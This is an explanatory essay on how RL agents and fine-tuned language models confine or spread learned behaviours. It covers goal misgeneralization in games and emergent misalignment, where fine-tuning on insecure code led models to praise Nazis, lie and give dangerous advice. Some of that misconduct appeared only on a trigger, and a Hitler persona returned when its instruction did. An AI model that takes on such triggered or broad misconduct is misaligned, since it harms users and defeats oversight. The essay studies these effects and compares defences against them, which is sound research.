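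Part of the difference may be that collecting surplus keys barely reduces this agent's return. The following estimate is original. The discount factor is 0.999, so a 50-step detour to collect useless keys reduces the value of the chests that follow by only about 5%, unless the agent runs out of time. If 10% of mazes have surplus keys, ignoring whether keys are surplus lowers the average return by 0.5%. An agent whose return is within 0.5% of the best possible could therefore still have no gate.

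The paper proves in general that if the fraction of training levels that distinguish the two goals is no larger than the margin by which training falls short of the optimum, then some policy within that margin of the optimum follows the proxy everywhere. The theorem doesn't show that gradient descent will find such a policy, so the biases of training still matter.

The required fraction varied between games:

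| Game | Rewarded goal | What agents pursued instead | Distinguishing levels that were enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keys and Chests | opening chests | collecting keys | about 10% |
| Cheese in the Corner | reaching the cheese | reaching the corner | about 10% |
| Cheese on a Dish | reaching the cheese | reaching the dish | about 1% |
| CoinRun | reaching the coin | reaching the right-hand end | 2% |

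Only the first game, Keys and Chests, needs a gate; in the others the agent has to follow a different cue. Agents needed about as much exposure to learn the gate as to learn the harder of the cheese games, although the agents in Keys and Chests also trained for twice as many steps. These results give no reason to think gates are unusually hard to learn.

Longer training helped a little, but the correction can be too slow to matter in practice. In Cheese on a Dish, with 0.1% distinguishing levels, agents gradually stopped pursuing the dish after 200 million steps. When such levels were rarer, even 1.5 billion steps were not enough to match the better training methods described below.

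The same game is relevant to the dispute between frequency and simplicity. The agent's input repeated the dish's position six times and gave the cheese's position once. With one copy of each, ordinary training was fairly robust even when few levels separated the dish from the cheese. Repeating the dish's position strengthens its signal without shortening the description "reach the dish". It also reduces the size of the weights needed, because a unit that reads six identical inputs needs a weight vector only 1/√6 (about 0.41) times as long as a unit that reads one to produce the same output. A stronger signal can therefore make a function simpler when simplicity is measured by weight size, but not when it is measured by description length.

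### Choosing the mazes that expose the mistake

In ordinary training, the agent encounters surplus keys only as often as they appear in the training mixture. The method in the paper's title instead trains on levels with high regret, the difference between the best possible return on a level and the agent's actual return. An agent that hoards keys has high regret in mazes with surplus keys, so the method keeps training it on those mazes.

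The most flexible version, ACCEL, stores high-regret levels and makes edited copies of them, for example by moving a wall or a key. When the researchers gave it the exact regret, agents learned the intended goal at every positive value of α tested, down to one maze in 100,000. ACCEL found the rare mazes and multiplied them, so the agent trained on far more of them than the original mixture contained. The result therefore doesn't show that a network can learn the gate from so few examples. If the edits could also change the numbers of keys and chests, the method worked even when the mixture had no surplus keys.

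Calculating the exact regret meant checking 21,600 possible orders of collecting keys and chests for each maze. When ACCEL instead estimated regret from the highest return the agent had achieved in a maze, it did worse than ordinary training. An agent rarely does well by chance in a maze with only three chests, so the estimate of the best possible return was too low, and so was the estimated regret. Every method used the same type of network, so the choice of mazes was enough to determine whether an agent learned when to stop collecting keys.

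### Shields after the monsters are gone

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Rohin Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) provides a cleaner case of an object losing its use. An agent earns reward by collecting apples on a grid where monsters chase it. A monster that touches the agent destroys the agent, unless the agent has a shield, which destroys the monster and is used up. A shield is therefore useful only while a monster remains, so its value has the form f·c.

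Training episodes were short, so monsters were a threat most of the time. In longer test episodes, the agent kept collecting shields after it had got rid of all the monsters. A gate that checked only whether any monster remained would have prevented this, so the complexity of the gate can't explain the failure here, as it might for the key collector. Longer training episodes fixed the problem by giving the agent experience of shields without monsters, which short episodes mostly left out.

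The result shows that an ungated value can arise, but it provides little evidence about how often one does. According to *More examples of goal misgeneralization*, a post about the paper, the researchers had this mechanism in mind from the start and adjusted the game quite a bit before they got clean results. At first the agent ran away from the monsters instead of collecting shields, so they made the monsters faster. They expected the agent to keep collecting shields because shields had mattered so much in training. That reasoning is closer to the frequent-signals explanation than to simplicity bias.

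### Trees worth chopping only when enough remain

Rohin Shah and colleagues also followed an agent as its behaviour became conditional. The agent earned reward by chopping trees, and it trained continuously in a world that never reset. New trees grew faster when more were standing, so the best long-run policy was to keep about seven or eight alive.

The agent first learned to chop trees no matter how few were left, and it wiped them out. The trees eventually grew back, and by the end of training the agent showed almost no tendency to chop when one to six trees remained and a strong tendency when there were seven or more. The paper shows one training run, which used 256 copies of the world in parallel, and reports that runs with other random seeds looked similar.

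The agent learned a broad response first and a condition on it later, as the theory of learning predicts. Its early policy of chopping every tree led to long periods without reward, which gave it evidence against that policy. But according to the post, the agent would never have recovered if extinct trees could not return. An agent that values a feature in every context can therefore change which examples it sees, whereas most of the supervised experiments described earlier had a fixed supply of examples.

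The tree example differs from the key example in two ways. Chopping a tree always gives an immediate reward, so the agent had to learn when chopping would reduce later reward by more than it gained. Chopping the last few trees is also harmful, not merely useless. Harmful contexts create stronger pressure against an ungated response, as in the earlier calculation of competing pathways.

The researchers had planned to use shields here too, but dropped them because the agent typically didn't even learn to collect them under continual training. They therefore never tested whether an agent whose training episodes stay the same eventually learns to collect a purely instrumental object only when it is useful.

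### Why value networks miss fine detail

All these experiments observed what agents did. A value network's limits could also delay it in learning to value an object only where it is useful. One such limit is spectral bias, the tendency of networks to learn the slowly varying parts of a function before the rapidly varying ones, which Yang, Ajay and Agrawal (2022) studied in *Overcoming the Spectral Bias of Neural Value Approximation*.

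Their simplest environment is a line from 0 to 1. The agent's reward is its position, and each of its two actions moves it according to a piecewise-linear rule with a few segments. The rules are simple, but the true value function is jagged because the rules are applied again at every step. Looking further ahead, or raising the discount factor from 0.1 towards 0.99, adds more fine detail to the value function.

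A network with four layers of 400 units produced a much smoother curve than the true one. Temporal-difference learning was not to blame, because the same network also failed when the researchers trained it directly on the correct values. Theory for very wide networks gives the reason. The error in each component of the function shrinks as

exp(−η·λ·t),

where η is the step size, t is the number of steps, and λ measures how strongly the network responds to that component. For ReLU networks, λ falls quickly as detail becomes finer. If a fine component has a λ one hundredth that of a coarse one, then by the time the coarse error has fallen to 1%, over 95% of the fine error remains.

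Whether a gate counts as fine detail depends on the input. In pixels, a maze with one locked chest and a maze with none can be almost identical, yet the key's value must drop from 1 to 0 between them. If earlier layers already turn the chest into a strong signal, the layer that computes value receives very different inputs for the two mazes, and the drop is much easier to learn. Spectral bias should therefore delay learning of the gate most in an agent that is still learning to detect chests.

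With the data fixed at 2,000 recorded moves, Yang and colleagues also tripled the network's depth to 12 layers. This did not fix the poor fit, but training the original network for 2,000 epochs instead of 400 did. The original network therefore had enough capacity and needed longer training. This counts against a simple form of the capacity reply, though the researchers did not vary the network's width, and the environment contained nothing like a key.

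Their remedy was to pass the input through sine waves of various frequencies before the ordinary layers. The network then fit the jagged function in 400 epochs. On two simulated walking tasks, it matched the standard network's performance with a quarter as many updates on one and a sixth as many on the other. The sine waves also make learning more local, so correcting the value of one state changes the values of others less. This might help an agent learn sooner to value the key only where it is useful, but each correction would carry over to fewer unfamiliar mazes.

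### Larger agents with a stronger simplicity bias

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2024) found in *SimBa* that large agents do better with more simplicity bias, though we might expect the opposite if a bias towards smooth functions slows value networks down. They measured simplicity bias by giving networks random weights and checking how much their outputs varied at high frequencies, with less variation earning a higher score. To score well on this measure, the SimBa architecture rescales its inputs and internal signals to keep their sizes steady, and it has a direct path that can carry the input through the network unchanged.

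The researchers widened the actor and critic from 0.1 million to 17 million parameters and trained them on simulated humanoid control tasks. Agents with a plain network got worse as they grew, while agents with SimBa got better. On a harder set of tasks, SimBa's average return was 550 points higher than the plain network's. Among the four architectures compared, those with higher simplicity scores gained more from added size.

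The larger agents that worked well had an architecture that strengthened simplicity bias, which is a problem for the idea that size alone frees an agent from it. But the evidence that the bias caused the improvement is weak. The comparison covers only four architectures, and SimBa's rescaling also makes training more stable, which could raise returns whatever functions the network is biased toward. The score comes from untrained networks with two inputs, so it doesn't show what a trained critic learned.

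Yang and colleagues' results don't directly contradict this, even though both groups used the same learning algorithm on simulated robots. Yang and colleagues helped a network fit finer detail without adding parameters, which mainly made it learn faster. Lee and colleagues made networks much larger. Both changes may also have helped by stopping updates from destabilizing each other, so we can't infer from a higher return which kind of function is better for estimating value.

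We also can't tell from return whether an agent has a gate, because an agent could walk well and still value some posture in situations where that posture no longer helps. The data also differed between agents in Lee and colleagues' experiments, because an agent that learns to walk visits different states from one that keeps falling over.

None of the experiments with keys, shields or trees varied the size of the network while holding the data fixed, so they don't show whether larger agents are better at learning in which situations an object is useful. To test this directly, researchers could record one agent's games, with a known share of surplus keys, and train critics of several widths on the same recordings. They could then remove the chest from a familiar maze, as in the test described earlier, to see which critics had a gate.

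## When fine-tuned language models confine a behaviour to its context

Language models allow a more controlled test, because researchers can choose exactly which contexts appear in the training data. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a small, specialized dataset. Suppose every example shows bad conduct in one domain, such as reckless medical advice. The model could learn "behave badly when giving medical advice", which is gated, or "behave badly", which is ungated. Both fit the data, as both ways of valuing a key fit mazes where a chest always remains.

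Unlike in the mazes, the model already behaves well in other domains when fine-tuning starts. Learning the new behaviour without limiting it to its context would overwrite that good behaviour, even though the new data contain nothing about those domains.

### From insecure code to general misconduct

The best-known test is in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), by Betley, Tan and colleagues. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. The users had not asked for flaws, and the answers did not mention them. Afterwards the model praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. Models fine-tuned on secure code did not. This spread from a narrow task to general misconduct is called emergent misalignment.

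How often the model gives misaligned answers depends on the questions. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that 20% of answers were misaligned on eight questions the researchers had selected for interesting results, but only 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) add in *Conditional misalignment* that the 20% rose to 65% when the prompts resembled coding tasks. So the model only partly confined the behaviour to its context. It misbehaved in unrelated conversations, but did so about three times as often when the context resembled its training.

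The effect is weaker in some smaller models. Betley and colleagues reported a rate of 4.7% for a Qwen coding model with 32 billion parameters, and a replication in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) found 6.6% among coherent answers.

In another version of the experiment, the insecure code appeared only when the prompt contained a trigger. According to The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler*, the model became misaligned only when the trigger was present. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, got the same result with 6,000 insecure examples that contained a trigger and 6,000 secure ones that did not. The secure examples show the model when not to misbehave, so both sides of the argument would expect it to confine the misbehaviour to prompts with the trigger.

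### A cue that never changes

A cue can confine the behaviour even if it appears in every training example. Saxena (2026), in *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned three models with 8 to 14 billion parameters only on harmful medical advice. Every training request included the same formatting instruction. On general questions, 0.0% to 1.0% of answers were misaligned without the instruction and 12.2% to 22.8% with it. The higher rates were about the same as those of models fine-tuned without any cue. Adding harmless medical examples to the training data made little difference.

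This seems to contradict the simplicity argument, which predicts an ungated response when the context never changes. But Saxena's harmful-only data contained no good conduct to compare with the bad, so they didn't show whether the cue or something else was responsible for the bad conduct. Training mazes without a key do provide such a comparison, showing the network that the key matters and that a chest alone is worth nothing.

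An original calculation shows what can happen in such a case. Suppose a linear model must raise its output by 1, and two features are present in every example: the topic, with strength s, and the cue, with strength t. Starting from zero, gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to the strength of its feature, so the cue ends up supplying

t²/(s² + t²)

of the response. If the cue is three times as strong as the topic, it supplies 90%, and removing it removes 90% of the behaviour. This model has no interaction term, so it has no gate. It has attached the behaviour to the cue itself. That would fit Saxena's results, because the cue brought out misconduct on questions that had nothing to do with medicine.

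Confinement was weaker for harmful financial advice. With the cue, 21% to 40% of answers were misaligned, and without it, 6% to 16% still were. Saxena suggests that financial ideas are too widespread in a model's general knowledge to isolate. Rewording the medical cue roughly halved its effect in the one model tested, so the model had not just memorized the exact wording.

### Attempts to teach only the narrow behaviour

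Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues, in *Selective Generalization*, fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on harmful medical advice and tried to keep its misconduct within medicine. Mixing in about 300 examples of good conduct in other areas made the model slightly less aligned on general questions. Giving these examples more weight helped, but the model then learned less of the medical behaviour.

Two other methods gave a better compromise. One penalized the model when its predictions on the examples of good conduct moved away from the original model's, as measured by KL divergence. The other, direct preference optimization, trained the model to prefer good answers to bad ones. Neither removed the trade-off, although longer training with the KL penalty reduced it.

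A second experiment is closer to the example of the key and the chest. The researchers fine-tuned a small model on problems about greatest common divisors. In some of them, the user proposed a correct answer and the assistant confirmed it. The user never proposed a wrong answer, so the data never showed when to disagree. Afterwards the model confirmed wrong answers more often, even when it had shown that it knew the right ones. This happened more in other areas of mathematics than in questions about capital cities or medicine. The model had partly lost the condition that it should agree only when the user is right.

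They also used a toy example to study how much contrast a model needs. They trained a language model to assign colours to points, each paired with a word. When they changed the rule only for words naming positive emotions, accuracy fell to zero on every other category of words. Adding examples with one word from another category corrected that word but usually did little for the rest of its category. With five words, the correction began to spread to the others. Accuracy recovered fastest for random strings and slowest for negative emotions, which are closest in meaning to positive ones. The model therefore learned to confine the new rule more easily when the contexts were easier to tell apart.

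### Four defences compared

Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, had more success with a similar number of examples. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B separately on bad conduct in code, law, medicine and security, with 5,400 examples in each domain. Their study, which they presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, compared these defences:

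- a KL penalty that keeps the model's predictions close to the original model's
- a penalty on the distance between the two models' internal features
- persona steering, which adds an "evil" direction to the model's activity during training so that the weights don't need to supply it
- interleaving harmless conversations with the harmful examples, at 5% of their number, or about 270

They tested random harmless conversations and ones that misaligned models predicted much worse than an aligned model did, leaving out refusals. The figures below are averages over the four domains.

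| Defence | Misaligned answers to general questions | Misaligned answers in the trained domain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8% | 35.7% |
| KL penalty | 1.6% | 19.2% |
| Feature distance | 18.8% | 36.0% |
| Persona steering | 0.8% | 22.8% |
| Random harmless conversations | 2.2% | 35.5% |
| Selected harmless conversations | 1.0% | 36.3% |

The KL penalty and persona steering mostly made the model learn less of the behaviour. Adding harmless conversations to the training data confined the behaviour to the trained domain without weakening it there. A model with 7 billion parameters therefore has enough capacity to restrict a behaviour to one context, and a few hundred contrasting examples can be enough for it to learn to do so.

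This gives a rough upper limit on the gate's description length. If each harmless conversation saved 2 bits, 270 of them would justify a gate up to 540 bits long. The 2-bit figure is invented, and a whole conversation could save many more. Selecting conversations that misaligned models predict badly increases the saving per example, which may be why it worked better than choosing at random.

The two studies applied the KL penalty to different data, which may explain why it worked better for Azarbal and colleagues. They applied it to good conduct in other contexts, where the model should not show the trained behaviour. Kaczér and colleagues applied it to the harmful examples, so it opposed the behaviour they were trying to teach.

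It is less clear why mixing in harmless data worked in only one of the studies. Azarbal and colleagues' main set of good conduct had only 221 distinct examples, and a more varied set did better. They also counted an answer as misaligned if it scored below 80 out of 100, while Kaczér and colleagues used a threshold of 30. Kaczér and colleagues' figures come from single runs.

### Confined to a context, but still broad

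A model that rarely gives misaligned answers to general questions may still have learned more than the narrow behaviour it was trained on. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. Fewer than 0.4% of answers to general questions were misaligned, even when 90% of the data was insecure code. But when a prompt asked for the answer in a code template, the rate was 22.3% for a model trained on 20% insecure code and 25.0% for one trained on 90%. Replacing a tenth of the data with ordinary conversations was enough to confine most of the misaligned answers to coding contexts.

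Within those contexts, the misconduct was as varied as before. In another experiment, the training data consisted of recipes, and only the fish recipes contained poison. When 20% of the recipes were poisonous, the model gave no misaligned answers to general questions. But when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned. A gate can limit where a behaviour appears without making the behaviour more specific. Here, the model had learned something closer to "behave badly when fish are involved" than "put poison in fish recipes".

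The model also confined its misaligned behaviour to the coding context, though not perfectly, when the contrasting examples came later. After training on insecure code followed by 10,000 examples of good conduct, it gave misaligned answers to 0.41% of questions with the coding template, about ten times the rate without it.

### Naming the behaviour during training

Inoculation prompting uses an instruction as the cue. Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on Spanish answers to mathematics problems, written in capital letters. They included the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" during training and removed it for testing. The model then almost always answered in English but still often used capitals. Similarly, adding an instruction to be a malicious assistant while training on insecure code greatly reduced emergent misalignment, although the model still wrote insecure code.

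Tan and colleagues explain that the instruction makes the unwanted behaviour less surprising. If the model already speaks Spanish when told to, the Spanish in the training answers causes little error, so gradient descent pushes the model only weakly towards speaking Spanish everywhere. Instructions that didn't describe the behaviour failed to prevent emergent misalignment. But after the researchers taught a model that a character called Bob spoke Spanish, "You are Bob" worked as an inoculation. In *Inoculation Prompting*, a separate paper with the same main title, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tested the method in four other settings and found that instructions worked better if they brought out the behaviour more strongly before fine-tuning.

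These results suggest why a model can confine a behaviour to a cue that never changes in training. The original model already connects the instruction to the behaviour, so fine-tuning doesn't have to create that connection. Inoculation may work less well if the original model doesn't readily follow the instruction. In experiments by Kaczér and colleagues, it reduced misaligned answers to general questions only from 18.8% to 11.5% on average.

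The instruction can also become a trigger for the behaviour. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on data that leads it to adopt the persona of Adolf Hitler. Without inoculation, the model gave Hitler's name as its own in 31% of answers to a prompt in the training format. Inoculated models usually stopped doing so, but the rate was close to 100% when the researchers put the instruction back. An instruction never to adopt unexpected characters, the opposite of the one used in training, often brought the persona back too, so the models were responding partly to the instruction's wording and not only to its meaning.

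When DeepSeek-V3.1 learned from answers that included written reasoning, the original instruction triggered misalignment in 3.1% of cases, compared with 18.4% for a model trained on answers produced without reasoning.

### When contrast strengthens a behaviour

Contrasting examples can help a model learn a behaviour as well as limit where it appears. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found cases where a model barely learned a trait from examples associated with it. When they added similar clean examples that lacked a cue, the model learned to show the trait when the cue was present. This happened with both misalignment and harmless traits, such as an old-fashioned persona. The effect was strongest when the clean examples closely matched the others in everything but the cue and the trait.

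They explain this with a regression model that has one feature for the task and one for the cue. If both are always present, either could account for the trait. A penalty on the weights then favours the stronger feature, which they assume is the task. The clean examples contain the task without the trait, so the model learns to associate the trait with the cue instead.

This is the same competition as in the calculation above, but here the task is stronger than the cue. Saxena's formatting instruction may have been strong enough to outweigh the task without contrasting examples, whereas the cues used by Clarke and colleagues usually were not. Neither paper tests this explanation. Clarke and colleagues also note that their model doesn't explain why enough of the original examples can sometimes teach the trait without clean ones.

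The most useful contrast for showing when a key matters would be a familiar maze that differs only in having no chest left. Unrelated mazes without keys would help much less.

### Larger models spread the behaviour more

If the capacity reply is right, ungated responses should mostly appear in small networks or after narrow training. Schreiber and Goldstein tested GPT-4o and 12 open models with 4 to 671 billion parameters, and found that misconduct spread further beyond the training context in larger models. After training on insecure code, only two of the open models became misaligned in both runs, and both had more than 200 billion parameters. The correlation between model size and misalignment was 0.67 after training on insecure code and 0.90 after training on reckless medical advice.

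This is evidence against the idea that size alone produces a gate. But the harmful data contained no contrasting examples, so a gate would not have reduced the error at any model size. The behaviour can also spread in smaller models. The 7-billion-parameter model in the study by Kaczér and colleagues gave misaligned answers to 20% to 26% of general questions after training on bad legal, medical or security advice.

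The order of learning is harder to reconcile with the simplicity argument, which implies that models should learn the ungated response first. In the cases where training on insecure code led to general misalignment, Schreiber and Goldstein found that the models had learned an average of 93% of the narrow task before the misalignment became detectable. In five of the seven cases, stopping training early avoided the misalignment, and the models still learned at least 90% of the task. A small general shift could have been present earlier without reaching statistical significance. With medical training, the misalignment appeared much sooner, when the models had learned an average of 39% of the task.

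Changing the learning-rate schedule may not be enough to make a model learn a narrower solution. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried several schedules for one Qwen model trained on risky financial advice. No schedule gave clearly better general conduct at the same or lower training loss.

### Traits and contexts learned in pretraining

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, describe a leading explanation in which fine-tuning can cause general misconduct by strengthening features, learned in pretraining, that represent misaligned characters. They produced misalignment rates of up to 62% in previously aligned models by strengthening individual features directly. They traced the features to web documents with recurring stories about villains and domination. *Persona Features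 Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that one such "toxic persona" feature became more active with as little as 5% incorrect data.

Pretraining has therefore already given the model most of what it needs to represent "behave badly", so fine-tuning has to add little description length. The same is true of many possible gates that would confine the behaviour to one context, because the model can already recognize code, medical questions and instructions. Since both the general and the gated behaviour add unusually little description length in these experiments, the results don't show how much a network would need to build a gate without pretraining.

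These experiments also concern behaviours and personas, not cached instrumental values. Writing insecure code was never a way to get reward that later stopped working, and the models learned by imitating fixed answers, without estimating how much reward would follow. Even the model that learned to agree with users gives only indirect evidence about values, because its answers show that it agreed in the wrong context but not whether anything inside it treated agreement as good.
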